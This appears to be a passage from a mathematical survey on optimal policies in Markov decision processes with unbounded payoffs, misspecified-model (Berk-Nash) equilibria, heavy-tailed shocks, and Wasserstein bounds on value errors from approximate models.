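Schäl's condition is a uniform version of the attainment condition in the verification theorem. A decision maker who follows $\pi$ until date $n$ and a nearly optimal policy afterwards earns about $\delta^nE_\pi[v^*(s_n)]$ from then on. Under Schäl's condition, this amount therefore cannot stay positive in the limit, whatever the policy $\pi$.

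Earlier work assumed payoffs with an upper bound. Dufour and Genadot replace that bound with uniform integrability over all policies. For every date $t$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there must be a closed set of histories such that histories outside it contribute less than $\varepsilon$ to the expectation of $\max(1,r^+)$ at date $t$ under every policy. Within the set, payoffs must be bounded above and strongly coercive. Strong coercivity means that if states converge and payoffs do not fall to $-\infty$, some subsequence of the actions converges to an available action that pays at least the upper limit of those payoffs. This holds if payoffs are upper semicontinuous and action sets are compact and do not lose actions at a limit. Transitions must be weakly continuous, except on sets of histories that are unlikely under every policy. Under these conditions, an optimal policy exists if some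 policy has a value above $-\infty$.

The proof first uses coercivity and weak continuity to show that any sequence of policies with values above a fixed level has a subsequence whose distributions over histories converge to that of some policy. It then shows that the value is upper semicontinuous. The reversed Fatou lemma applies to the expected payoff at each date, and so to the sum up to date $n$. By Schäl's condition, later dates add at most $\varepsilon_n$ under any policy, with $\varepsilon_n \to 0$. The value of the limit policy is therefore at least the upper limit of the values along the subsequence.

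The two requirements guard against different failures.

| Problem, $\delta$ | Most that payoffs from date $n$ on can be worth | Unbounded payoffs at a single date | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hordijk and Tijms from state 1, 0.5 | 2 for every $n$ | no | none |
| Vanishing prizes, 0.9 | 0 for $n \ge 2$ | yes, and prizes above any $K$ can be worth almost 0.9 | none |
| Damped stopping from state 1, 0.5 | $2n/(n+1)^2$ for $n \ge 1$ | no | stop in state 2 |

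Dufour and Genadot give an example with states in $[0,1]$ and whole-number actions $a$. The payoff is $a^{-2}/\sqrt s$ for $0 < s \le \tfrac12$, $-a/\sqrt{1-s}$ for $\tfrac12 < s < 1$, zero at $s = 0$ and $-\infty$ at $s = 1$. Above $\tfrac12$ every whole number is available, so the action sets are not compact, but large actions lower the payoff too much to matter. Gains are unbounded near 0, but states there are rare. At the first date, states below $\varepsilon$ contribute at most $4\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the expected gain, or 0.04 for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Expected gains at date $t$ are at most a constant multiple of $t^{5/2}2^{-t}$, so Schäl's condition holds without discounting.

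They also show that their theorem includes a model that Jaśkiewicz and Nowak solved through the Bellman equation in 2011. In that model the system can move only from one set in a sequence to the next, and the discounted sum of the largest payoffs on these sets is finite. The damped problem satisfies Schäl's condition, but its discounted sum is not finite because it diverges like $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$.

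The theorem is general, but it gives neither the value function nor a way to compute it. The optimal policy may depend on the starting distribution and on the whole history. For countably many states, Hordijk's theorem then gives a stationary optimal policy, under its assumption on absolute payoffs. The suprema over all policies can also be hard to check directly, so Dufour and Genadot give a sufficient condition that can be verified one period at a time. One bounds the positive payoffs at each date by a function of the history, then checks that, after every history and action, the part of that function's expectation outside a suitable closed set is small.

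## Do the conditions hold in standard economic models?

Conditions that involve every policy at once are hard to check, so economists prefer ones they can check using a single period's equations. Anderson and colleagues proved a theorem with such conditions for decision makers who may have the wrong model of their world (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2024). Several standard models meet these conditions only after one changes variables or rules out some extreme actions or beliefs. Models whose shocks have an infinite mean usually fail them.

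### A decision maker with the wrong model

The decision maker does not know the true transition law $Q$ and considers a family of candidate laws $Q_\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges over a compact set $\Theta$. The true law need not belong to this family. A Berk-Nash equilibrium consists of a probability distribution over states and actions and a belief about $\theta$. Every action in use must be optimal under the belief, and the belief must give weight only to the candidates that best fit the observed transitions. The distribution must also stay the same from one period to the next under the true law.

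The best-fitting candidates have the smallest relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a transition and the candidate's probability, averaged over the equilibrium distribution. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) gives a reason to study such equilibria. In many learning problems, if a decision maker who cares only about the current payoff settles on an action, that action must be a Berk-Nash action.

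This example simplifies one in Anderson and colleagues. A producer sees a productivity level $z$, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, chooses an input $a$ and earns $z\ln a$ minus a cost. The true cost is $a^2\varepsilon$, where the shock $\varepsilon$ has mean 2. The producer believes that the cost is $a\varepsilon$ and that $\varepsilon$ is exponential with an unknown mean $\theta$. Given $\theta$, the producer chooses $a = z/\theta$, which averages $0.5/\theta$. The true cost per unit of input, $a\varepsilon$, therefore averages $2 \times 0.5/\theta = 1/\theta$. The best-fitting exponential distribution has that mean, so $\theta = 1/\theta$ and hence $\theta = 1$. In equilibrium the producer uses the input $z$, while someone who knew the true cost would use $\sqrt z/2$. The producer uses twice the best amount at $z = 1$ and 40% of it at $z = 0.04$.

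For a belief $\nu$ over $\Theta$, the decision maker solves the Bellman equation with the averaged law $\bar Q_\nu = \int Q_\theta\,\nu(d\theta)$:

$$v(s) = \max_a \int \{r(s,a,s') + \delta v(s')\}\,\bar Q_\nu(ds'|s,a).$$

The payoff may depend on the next state. Behaviour can be optimal under the belief only if the Bellman equation has a solution and a best action exists. Ghosh (2024), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, proves that an equilibrium exists when states and actions are compact and the model has certain monotonicity properties. Compactness makes continuous payoffs bounded. Anderson and colleagues allow unbounded payoffs. Their proof extends a theorem about finitely many states and actions using nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the real line.

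### The three conditions

To state the theorem's conditions for unbounded payoffs, assume that the action set is compact and the same at every state, that the payoff is continuous, and that states have a norm $\|s\|$.

- Payoffs grow at most linearly. For some $A, B > 0$, $|r(s,a,s')| \le A + B\max\{\|s\|,\|s'\|\}$.
- Under every candidate law, the expected size of the next state has a limit. For some $C, D > 0$,
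$$\int \|s'\|\,Q_\theta(ds'|s,a) \le C + \frac{D}{(1+\delta)B+\delta D}\,\|s\|.$$
- The map $(\theta,s,a) \to Q_\theta(\cdot|s,a)$ is continuous in $W_1$, and every $Q_\theta(\cdot|s,a)$ has a finite first moment.

The fraction in the second condition is there to make the Bellman operator preserve a slope. Suppose that $|f(s)| \le E + (B+D)\|s\|$, and let $m$ be the expected size of the next state after some action. The larger of two sizes is at most their sum, so

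$$\left|\int\{r+\delta f\}\,d\bar Q_\nu\right| \le A + \delta E + B\|s\| + \{B+\delta(B+D)\}\,m.$$

The expression in braces equals $(1+\delta)B+\delta D$, the denominator of the fraction. Inserting the bound on $m$ therefore leaves exactly $D\|s\|$ from the last term, and

$$|Tf(s)| \le A + \delta E + \{(1+\delta)B+\delta D\}\,C + (B+D)\|s\|.$$

So $Tf$ has the same slope bound as $f$, though perhaps a different intercept.

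The fraction is always below $1/\delta$, because

$$\frac1\delta - \frac{D}{(1+\delta)B+\delta D} = \frac{(1+\delta)B}{\delta\{(1+\delta)B+\delta D\}} > 0.$$

Conversely, any growth factor $\lambda < 1/\delta$ is allowed, because setting $D = \lambda(1+\delta)B/(1-\delta\lambda)$ makes the fraction equal to $\lambda$. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $B = 1$, the required $D$ is about 5.4 for a growth factor of 0.8, 36.3 for 1.05 and 209 for 1.1. The second condition is therefore the drift condition with an added constant, and the size of $B$ does not limit how fast states may grow.

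### Existence from the weighted norm

The weighted-norm proof applies with $w(s) = K+\|s\|$. Averaging over $\theta$ preserves the growth bound. If $\lambda_0$ is the fraction above, then

$$\int w\,d\bar Q_\nu \le K + C + \lambda_0\|s\| \le \lambda w(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\{\lambda_0,\,1+C/K\}.$$

Any $K > \delta C/(1-\delta)$ gives $\delta\lambda < 1$. Expected payoffs are at most $A + BC + B(1+\lambda_0)\|s\|$ in absolute value, and this is at most some multiple of $w$. The Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution that grows at most linearly, whatever the slope of the linear bound, and that solution is the value function.

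For an optimal policy, $\bar Q_\nu$ must be continuous in $W_1$. By the dual form of the distance,

$$W_1\big(\bar Q_\nu(\cdot|s_k,a_k),\bar Q_\nu(\cdot|s,a)\big) \le \int W_1\big(Q_\theta(\cdot|s_k,a_k),Q_\theta(\cdot|s,a)\big)\,\nu(d\theta).$$

If $(s_k,a_k) \to (s,a)$, the distances on the right tend to 0 uniformly in $\theta$, because $\Theta$ is compact and the map is jointly continuous. The existence theorem for $W_1$-continuous transitions then gives an optimal stationary policy.

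### A gap in the published proof

In their appendix, Anderson and colleagues instead use the class of continuous functions that satisfy $|f(s)| \le E+(B+D)\|s\|$ for some $E$ that may depend on the function. To measure the distance between two functions, they take the largest gap on each of a growing sequence of compact sets, cap it at 1, and sum the results with weights $2^{-n}$. Convergence in this metric is uniform convergence on compact sets. They state that the class is complete and that $T$ is a contraction on it.

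The class is not complete. On the real line, $f_n(s) = \min(n,s^2)$ is bounded, so it belongs to the class with $E = n$. On $[-k,k]$ it equals $s^2$ whenever $n \ge k^2$. The sequence therefore converges to $s^2$, which lies outside the class because it grows faster than any linear function.

$T$ is not even continuous in this metric. In the autoregressive model, let $f_n$ be a continuous function that rises from 0 on $[-n,n]$ to $c_n$ outside $[-n-1,n+1]$. If the metric uses the compact sets $[-n,n]$, the distance from $f_n$ to the zero function is at most $2^{-n}$. But normal noise can move the state from 0 past $n+1$ in one step, so if $c_n$ is large enough, $Tf_n$ exceeds $T0$ by more than 1 at state 0. The distance between $Tf_n$ and $T0$ is then 1, the largest possible.

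Fixing the intercept closes the gap. Let

$$E = \frac{A+\{(1+\delta)B+\delta D\}C}{1-\delta}.$$

The bound on $Tf$ then has the same intercept $E$, so $T$ maps the class of functions whose bound has intercept $E$ and slope $B+D$ into itself. This smaller class is closed under uniform convergence on compact sets, and $T$ is a contraction in the weighted norm. The Bellman equation therefore still has a solution, with the bound $|v^*(s)| \le E+(B+D)\|s\|$. For the autoregressive example with payoff $s'$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the bound is about $122+6.4|s|$, and the true value is $2.86s+35.7$. Anderson and colleagues also use the faulty metric to compare the full model with truncated versions of it, and that comparison needs a separate argument.

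### Uniform integrability of densities

The theorem also makes two uniform integrability assumptions about beliefs. Let $h_\theta(s'|s,a)$ be the density of the true law relative to the candidate $Q_\theta$. This density is above 1 where the candidate understates the probability of a transition. The first assumption is that, for states in any compact set, some power $h_\theta^{1+\eta}$ with $\eta > 0$ is uniformly integrable with respect to the candidate laws. The second is that the relative entropies are uniformly integrable with respect to all stationary distributions. Together they ensure that a limit of best-fitting candidates also fits best. One can instead replace the second with the assumption that the true law is among the candidates, or that a single candidate fits best at every state and action.

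Neither assumption guarantees that the maximum in the Bellman equation is attained. In the example of vanishing prizes, suppose the true law is the only candidate. Both assumptions then hold, because the density is 1 everywhere and the relative entropy is 0. If the start state is $-1$ on the real line, both growth conditions also hold, because the expected size of the next state never exceeds the current size. There is still no best action at the start, because transitions are not continuous in $W_1$.

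### The autoregressive model

In Anderson and colleagues' version, $s' = \rho s + \kappa a + \sigma\xi$ with $a$ between $-1$ and $1$, the payoff is $s'$, and the decision maker has to learn $\rho$, $\kappa$ and $\sigma$. They conclude that, with noise, an equilibrium exists exactly when the true $\rho$ is below 1.

That threshold comes from stationarity, since the Bellman equation allows more persistence. A stationary distribution requires the true law to pull the state back, and the paper's sufficient condition is that $E|s'|$ is at most a constant plus a factor below 1 times $|s|$. For the value function, the factor only has to be below $1/\delta$ under the laws the decision maker believes in. For $\delta = 0.9$ and $\kappa = \sigma = 1$, the two thresholds are as follows.

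| $\rho$ | Value function | State if the decision maker always pushes up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | $2.86s+35.7$ | settles to a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 2.78 |
| 1.00 | $10s+100$ | mean and variance rise by 1 each period |
| 1.05 | $19.1s+181.8$ | mean grows without limit from any start above $-20$ |
| 1.20 | infinite above $s = -5$ | mean grows without limit from any start above $-5$ |

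For $\rho$ between 1 and 1.11, the decision problem has a finite value and an optimal policy, but there is no long-run distribution and hence no equilibrium.

The growth condition applies to every candidate law, including the wrong ones. Anderson and colleagues allow candidates with $\rho$ up to 2, for which the value is infinite at $\delta = 0.9$. They therefore restrict the candidates to $\rho \le 1$, find an equilibrium, and note that it is also an equilibrium of the original problem, because the true parameters fit best in both problems. This is valid because the definition of equilibrium requires the Bellman equation to have a solution only under the equilibrium belief.

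The example needs a second restriction, which they do not make. They call the check of the density assumption straightforward, but it fails for their parameter set. Suppose that the true $\sigma$ is 1 and a candidate has a smaller $\sigma$. The expectation of $h^{1+\eta}$ under the candidate is the integral over $t$ of a constant times

$$\exp\left\{-\frac{(1+\eta)(t-\mu_0)^2}{2} + \frac{\eta(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right\},$$

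where $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are the true and the candidate mean. The integral is infinite whenever $\sigma^2 < \eta/(1+\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.01$, that rules out every $\sigma$ below 0.0995. Since the parameter set includes $\sigma$ arbitrarily close to 0, no $\eta > 0$ works. Requiring $\sigma \ge \tfrac12$ fixes this for any $\eta$ below $\tfrac13$. The equilibrium itself is not in doubt, because one can verify it directly. The decision maker holds the true parameters as their belief and always pushes in the direction that raises the state.

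The restriction to models with noise matters too. In a version without actions or payoffs, if $\sigma = 0$ and $\rho > 1$, a system at 0 stays at 0, so the point mass at 0 is stationary and is an equilibrium. This contradicts Anderson and colleagues' claim that no equilibrium exists in this case.

Ghosh studies a variant in which the true noise is not normal but every candidate has normal noise. The decision maker still infers the correct persistence $\rho$, because fitting normal candidates amounts to least squares, which recovers $\rho$ as long as the noise has mean zero and finite variance.

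### Saving with logarithmic utility

In the savings example, a person has wealth $y$ and saves a share $a$ of it. A taste shock $z$, uniform on $[0,1]$, multiplies the utility of consumption, so the payoff is $z\ln((1-a)y)$. The person believes that next period's wealth satisfies

$$\ln y' = \alpha + \beta\ln(ay) + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is standard normal and $0 \le \beta < 1$. In truth the shock to wealth also depends on $z$.

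Anderson and colleagues state that the payoff meets the linear growth condition, but it does not when measured in wealth. If $z = 1$ and the person saves half, the payoff is about $-231$ at $y = 10^{-100}$ and falls without limit as $y$ approaches 0. The bound $A+B\max\{\|s\|,\|s'\|\}$, however, stays near a fixed number when wealth is small in both periods. The payoff also falls without limit at any given wealth as the share saved approaches 1.

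Log wealth solves the first problem and a limit on the share saved solves the second. Let $\ell = \ln y$, give the state $(\ell,z)$ the norm $|\ell|+z$, and let $a$ lie in $[\epsilon,1-\epsilon]$. Then

$$|r| \le |\ell| + \ln(1/\epsilon), \qquad E(|\ell'|+z') \le \beta|\ell| + |\alpha| + \beta\ln(1/\epsilon) + 1.3.$$

The growth factor is $\beta$, which is below 1. If two state-action pairs receive the same noise, their next log wealths differ by at most $\beta|\ell-\tilde\ell| + \beta|\ln a-\ln\tilde a|$, so transitions are continuous in $W_1$. All three conditions hold.

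The limit on the share costs almost nothing. Without it, the optimal share is

$$a^*(z) = \frac{0.5\,\delta\beta}{(1-\delta\beta)z+0.5\,\delta\beta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the optimal fraction saved is 0.56 at $z = 1$, 0.72 at $z = 0.5$ and 0.93 at $z = 0.1$. At $z = 0$ the person gets nothing from consuming and saves everything, so any upper limit below 1 on this fraction binds when $z$ is small enough. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the limit is 0.99, and it binds when $z$ is below 0.013. Saving 0.99 instead of the optimal fraction in such a period lowers total value by at most 0.013, and the expected discounted loss over all periods is below 0.002.

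We can also allow the full range of saving shares. The payoff is at most $\max(\ln y,0)$, and the weight $K+\max(\ln y,0)$ satisfies the drift condition for every share, since saving less lowers future wealth. The truncation theorem for payoffs without a lower bound then implies that an optimal policy exists. The Q-transform does not apply, because the expected best payoff tomorrow is $\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta\ln(ay))$, which falls to $-\infty$ as the share approaches 0.

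Anderson and colleagues also list utilities of the form $c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ among those that meet the linear growth condition, but these meet it only when $\gamma < 1$. The three cases below use the same law for wealth and restrict shares to $[\epsilon,1-\epsilon]$.

| Payoff from consuming $c$ | Linear growth in wealth | Linear growth in log wealth | Suitable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\sqrt c$ ($\gamma = 1/2$) | holds | fails at high wealth | $K+y$ |
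| $\ln c$ ($\gamma = 1$) | fails near zero | holds | $K+\lvert\ln y\rvert$ |
| $-1/c$ ($\gamma = 2$) | fails near zero | fails near zero | $K+1/y$ |

In the last row, $E[1/y'] = e^{1/2-\alpha}(ay)^{-\beta}$. Since $\beta < 1$, this grows more slowly than $1/y$ as wealth falls, so the drift condition holds for large enough $K$.

Labour income removes the difficulty near zero if it never falls below some positive number. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) makes this assumption for utilities that are unbounded below and shows that optimal consumption then stays away from zero. For the saver with income 1 or 2, payoff $-1/c$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the discounted future value lies between $-6.75$ and 0, and wealth is at least 1. Consuming everything therefore yields at least $-7.75$, while consuming $c$ yields at most $-1/c$, so consumption below 0.129 is never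 optimal. If we rule it out, payoffs lie between $-7.75$ and 0, and the theory for bounded payoffs applies.

### Shocks with infinite mean

Anderson and colleagues put an upper limit on the producer's cost shock, which makes the state space compact. This limit isn't necessary for the Bellman equation to have a solution. If the cost $c'$ is part of the next state, the payoff $z\ln a-c'$ grows linearly in magnitude with $c'$, as long as the input $a$ has a positive lower limit. The expected cost is $a\theta$ whatever the current state, so the growth factor is 0. The $W_1$ distance between exponential distributions with means $a\theta$ and $\tilde a\tilde\theta$ is $|a\theta-\tilde a\tilde\theta|$, so the cost distribution is continuous in $a$ and $\theta$ under this metric.

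The conditions fail if the cost shock has an infinite mean. The standard example is the Pareto distribution with tail index $\alpha$, for which the probability of a value above $t$ is $t^{-\alpha}$ for $t \ge 1$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ if $\alpha > 1$ and infinite otherwise. A producer who believes that $\alpha \le 1$ expects an infinite cost from every input, so every action is worth $-\infty$ and no real-valued function solves the Bellman equation.

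Shocks with infinite mean appear in applied work. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of tail indices. A shock's tail index determines which payoffs the theory can handle.

| Losses | Tail index | Linear payoff | Square-root payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | 0.6 to 0.7 | fails | holds |
| Banks' operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | fails for six lines | holds |
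| Marine losses of a French insurer | about 0.9 | fails | holds |
| Major damage insurance, Swiss regulatory defaults | mostly 1 to 2 | holds above 1, fails for some aircraft insurance | holds |

The evidence for an infinite mean is weaker than the point estimates suggest, because only two of the six operational indices below 1 are significantly below it at the 95 per cent level. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that infinite-mean models fit such data better overall, but adds that nobody can be sure a real data set came from an infinite-mean model.

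The last column holds because a payoff that grows like $\sqrt{|s|}$ needs only a finite expectation of the square root. For a Pareto shock $X$ with $\alpha = 0.7$, $E\sqrt X = 0.7/0.2 = 3.5$. If $s' = \rho s+a+X$ with $|a| \le 1$ and $\rho \ge 0$, then

$$E\sqrt{|s'|} \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{|s|} + 4.5,$$

and $K+\sqrt{|s|}$ is a valid weight for $\delta\sqrt\rho < 1$. Continuity in $W_1$ holds if $\sqrt{|s-t|}$ serves as the distance between states. Logarithmic payoffs tolerate every Pareto shock, since $E[\ln X] = 1/\alpha$ is finite for all $\alpha$. Wang and Blanchet list $1+\ln(1+d(s,s_0))$ among the common weights, and it fits this case.

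Limited liability also restores a finite value, but that value depends on the limit. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the expected loss is about 24 if losses are capped at a thousand, 208 if they are capped at a million and 1,668 if they are capped at a billion. Each thousandfold increase in the cap multiplies the expected loss by about eight.

In the autoregressive example with $\rho$ between 1 and 1.11, the value is finite but there is no stationary distribution. Noise with an infinite mean can also produce the reverse. With $\rho = 0.8$ and Pareto noise of index 0.7, the state converges to a stationary distribution, because old shocks fade geometrically and only the logarithm of the noise needs a finite mean. But the expected payoff $E[s']$ is infinite at every state.

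If the producer believes shocks are exponential but the true shock has an infinite mean, the Bellman equation is still well behaved, because its conditions concern only the candidate laws. However, no candidate fits better than any other. The logarithm of an exponential density falls linearly in the cost, so its expectation under the true law is $-\infty$ and the relative entropy is infinite for every $\theta$. With normal candidates, as in the autoregressive model, an infinite variance is enough to cause this.

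## How far does the value move when the model is truncated or wrong?

Solving an approximate model gives a value function and a policy that are both somewhat wrong. The tools used to prove existence also bound the error. The bound depends on the $W_1$ distance between the true and approximate transition laws, and the growth conditions keep it finite.

### The basic bound

Let $Q$ be the true transition law and $\hat Q$ the model's. Let $T$ and $\hat T$ be their Bellman operators, with the same payoffs, and $v$ and $\hat v$ their value functions. Suppose $\hat v$ has Lipschitz constant $k$ and $W_1(Q(\cdot|s,a),\hat Q(\cdot|s,a)) \le \eta$ for every state $s$ and action $a$.

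By the dual form of the distance, the expectations of $\hat v$ under the two laws differ by at most $k\eta$. Since $\hat v = \hat T\hat v$, it follows that $|T\hat v-\hat v| \le \delta k\eta$ at every state. Applying $T$ again multiplies a constant gap by $\delta$, so $T^n\hat v$ stays within $\delta k\eta(1+\delta+\dots+\delta^{n-1})$ of $\hat v$. If $T^n\hat v$ converges to $v$, then

$$|v(s)-\hat v(s)| \le \frac{\delta k\eta}{1-\delta} \quad\text{for every } s.$$

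*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) gives a shorter proof of this for bounded costs. It shows that $\|v-\hat v\| \le \delta\|v-\hat v\|+\delta k\eta$ and then rearranges, which requires $\|v-\hat v\|$ to be finite. The longer proof shows that it is finite whenever some weight function bounds both the payoffs and $\hat v$, and satisfies the drift condition under $Q$.

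Some such condition is necessary. If payoffs are zero and the state moves from $x$ to $x+1$, the functions 0 and $1/\delta^x$ both solve the Bellman equation. Here $\eta = 0$, but the gap between the two solutions is unbounded.

The autoregressive example with $\delta = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.8$, where $k = 3.57$, shows that the bound is tight. If the model overstates the mean of the next state by 0.1 everywhere, then $\eta = 0.1$ and the bound is $0.9\cdot3.57\cdot0.1/0.1 = 3.21$. The model's value function is $3.57s+35.36$ and the true one is $3.57s+32.14$, so the bound holds with equality.

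The bound can also be far too large. If the model has the right mean but a noise standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, then $\eta = 0.08$ and the bound is 2.56, but the values are identical because the payoff is linear. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also state their results in terms of the error in the expectation of the value function. That error is zero here.

### Errors that grow with the state

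If the model has the wrong persistence, no single $\eta$ works. With 0.81 in place of 0.8, the distance between the two laws is $0.01|s|$. Suppose instead that the distance is at most $\eta w(s)$, where $w$ satisfies the drift condition under $Q$ with factor $\lambda$, and $\hat v$ is $w$-bounded. The same steps in the weighted norm give

$$|v(s)-\hat v(s)| \le \frac{\delta k\eta}{1-\delta\lambda}\,w(s).$$

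For $w = 36+|s|$, the modulus is 0.945 and $\hat v$ has slope 3.69. The bound at state 0 is 21.7, while the true gap is 1.07.

Most of this slack comes from using the worst possible growth of $w$ in every period. An exact formula avoids that. For a fixed policy $\pi$, subtracting the two Bellman equations and expanding under the true law gives, if the tail vanishes,

$$v_\pi(s)-\hat v_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^\infty \delta^{t+1}E_\pi\left[\int\hat v_\pi\,dQ(\cdot|s_t,a_t)-\int\hat v_\pi\,d\hat Q(\cdot|s_t,a_t)\right].$$

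*Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust a learned model of its environment, uses this identity to weight model errors by how often the policy encounters them. In the example, always pushing up is optimal under both laws, so the identity applies to the optimal values. Bounding each term by $3.69\cdot0.01\,E|s_t|$ then gives a bound of 1.08.

### Why weak closeness is not enough

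Suppose that state 0 gives no reward and always leads back to 0, while any state $s > 0$ gives a reward of $s$ once and then leads to 0. The true value function is $v(s) = s$. A model is correct except that state 0 leads to some state $m$ with probability $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the model's probabilities converge to the true ones uniformly over all events, which is much stronger than weak convergence. With $\delta = 0.9$, the true value at state 0 is 0, but the model's value there depends on $m$.

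| Jump probability | $m = \sqrt n$ | $m = n$ | $m = n^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.61 | 8.26 | 82.6 |
| 1/100 | 0.89 | 8.92 | 892 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.28 | 8.99 | 8,992 |

The $W_1$ distance between the laws at state 0 is $m/n$, which tends to 0 only in the first case. The true value function has Lipschitz constant 1, so the basic bound is $9m/n$, and the numbers in the table are within 10 per cent of it. With bounded payoffs the prize could not grow, and small errors in probability would produce small errors in value.

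Closeness in $W_1$ does not bound the error in the value if the value function jumps. If the model sends the system to $1/n$ instead of 0, and states above 0 are worth 1 more than state 0, the error is $\delta$ for every $n$. *Dual-Frontier* calls the Lipschitz assumption indispensable for this reason.

### The loss from using the wrong model's policy

Let $\hat f$ be an optimal policy in the model. Used in the true system, it earns $v_{\hat f}$, and the loss splits into two parts:

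$$v-v_{\hat f} = (v-\hat v)+(\hat v-v_{\hat f}).$$

The basic bound applies to the first part of the loss, and the same argument with the policy fixed bounds the second, so the loss is at most $2\delta k\eta/(1-\delta)$.

The factor 2 cannot be reduced. Let the payoff be the state, and let the next state have mean 0.1 after action A and $-0.1$ after action B, whatever the current state. A model that gives both actions mean 0 is wrong by 0.1 for each. The two actions are equally good in that model, so always choosing B is optimal there. With $\delta = 0.9$, that policy actually earns 1.8 less than always choosing A, which equals the bound $2\cdot0.9\cdot0.1/0.1$.

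Zhou and colleagues also give a version that uses the Lipschitz constant of the true value function instead of the model's, but it has a second factor of $1/(1-\delta)$, which is 10 for $\delta = 0.9$. This version is useful when the model's value function is irregular, as it is when the model divides the state space into cells.

### Unbounded costs and a few stable policies

Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, bound the policy loss in a weighted norm. Restated for payoffs, their main result is

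$$\|v-v_{\hat f}\|_w \le \frac{\|T_{\hat f}\hat v-\hat v\|_w+\|T\hat v-\hat v\|_w}{1-\delta\lambda},$$

where $T_{\hat f}$ is the true Bellman operator with the policy fixed at $\hat f$. To compute the right-hand side, one solves the model and then applies each of the two true operators once. There is no need to solve the true problem.

The assumptions require the drift condition for only three policies, rather than for every action: the optimal policy $f$ of the true problem, the optimal policy $\hat f$ of the model, and a policy $g$ that is greedy for $\hat v$ in the true problem. The policy $\hat f$ must satisfy the condition under both the true law and the model's law. Under these assumptions $T$ need not be a contraction, because it maximises over all actions, and some of them may make the weight grow without bound.

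A linear example shows how this happens. Let $s' = 1.5s+a$ with payoff $-s^2-a^2$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $w = 1+s^2$. The optimal policy multiplies the state by 0.45 each period, so the weight never rises under it. But $T$ maps $-ps^2$ to

$$-\left(1+\frac{2.025\,p}{1+0.9p}\right)s^2.$$

The Bellman operator sends 0 to $-s^2$ and $-0.1s^2$ to $-1.186s^2$, so the weighted distance between the two functions grows from 0.1 to 0.186. When the continuation value is zero, the best action is to do nothing, and the state then grows by half each period.

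Bozkurt and colleagues get around this by comparing $v$ and $\hat v$ one direction at a time. Since $Tv = T_fv$ and $T\hat v \ge T_f\hat v$,

$$Tv-T\hat v \le T_fv-T_f\hat v \le \delta\lambda\|v-\hat v\|_w\,w.$$

In the other direction, $T\hat v = T_g\hat v$ and $Tv \ge T_gv$ give the same bound on $T\hat v-Tv$. Each direction uses the drift condition for a single policy.

Their inventory example shows the size of the gain. Stock ranges from $-500$ to 500, and the discount factor is 0.75. Daily demand is binomial with 10 trials. The true success probability is 0.4 and the true holding cost is 4, but the model uses 0.5 and 3.8. The weight is 1 plus a small multiple of the holding or shortage cost. With a multiple of 0.015, the drift condition holds for the required policies with $\lambda = 1.07$. The resulting bound is much tighter than the unweighted one at stocks between $-10$ and 10, and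 under the model's policy stock settles between $-8$ and 2. If the drift condition has to hold for every order size, the multiple can be at most 0.000175, and a constant weight then gives the tightest bound.

Engineers often replace noise by its mean and solve the deterministic problem. If the next state is $F(s,a)+N$, where the noise $N$ has mean zero, the $W_1$ distance between the laws of the noisy and deterministic next states is $E|N|$. Bozkurt and colleagues deduce that the weighted loss is at most $2\delta k\,E|N|/(1-\delta\lambda)$. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs the true loss is zero. They recover this by first adding a constant to the cost, which cancels the effect of the noise on the value without changing the ranking of policies.

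### The price of guarding against a wrong model

Instead of trusting the model, the decision maker can use the worst-case evaluation that Wang and Blanchet study, over all laws within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the model's. Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision* *Problems*, bound how much lower this robust value is than the ordinary one. Let payoffs depend on the current state, the action and the next state with Lipschitz constant $L_r$, and let the true law have Lipschitz constant $L$ with $\delta L < 1$. If the model is correct, their double sum simplifies to

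$$0 \le v(s)-v_{\text{robust}}(s) \le \frac{(1+\delta)L_r\,\varepsilon}{(1-\delta)(1-\delta L)}.$$

If the true law can be anywhere in the ball, the bound doubles, because two laws in the ball can be $2\varepsilon$ apart. The bound is linear in $\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the dimension of the state. It equals the basic bound for payoffs that also depend on the next state. In the autoregressive example with payoff $s+s'$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 6.79. This is exact because the worst law lowers the mean by 0.1 every period.

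However, their theorem does not cover that case. For unbounded payoffs, it requires $\delta$ to be below a threshold, about 0.44 here. This threshold comes from a weight of the form $1+|s|$, and a weight $K+|s|$ with large $K$ would relax it. The theorem also requires bounded payoffs if the state space is unbounded and the ball uses $W_1$. For every $m$, such a ball contains a law that puts probability $\varepsilon/m$ at distance $m$, so linear payoffs are not uniformly integrable over the ball. A $W_2$ ball avoids this because it bounds second moments.

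In the numerical example, a player tosses ten coins per round and bets on whether the next number of heads will be higher or lower. The next toss doesn't depend on the last, so $L = 0$, and with $\delta = 0.45$ the bound is $2.64\varepsilon$.

### Models learned from data

Wasserstein distance suits models estimated from samples. For example, the empirical distribution of a normal sample converges to the normal distribution in $W_1$ as the sample grows. Its total variation distance from the normal distribution stays at the maximum for every sample size, because it puts all its probability on finitely many points.

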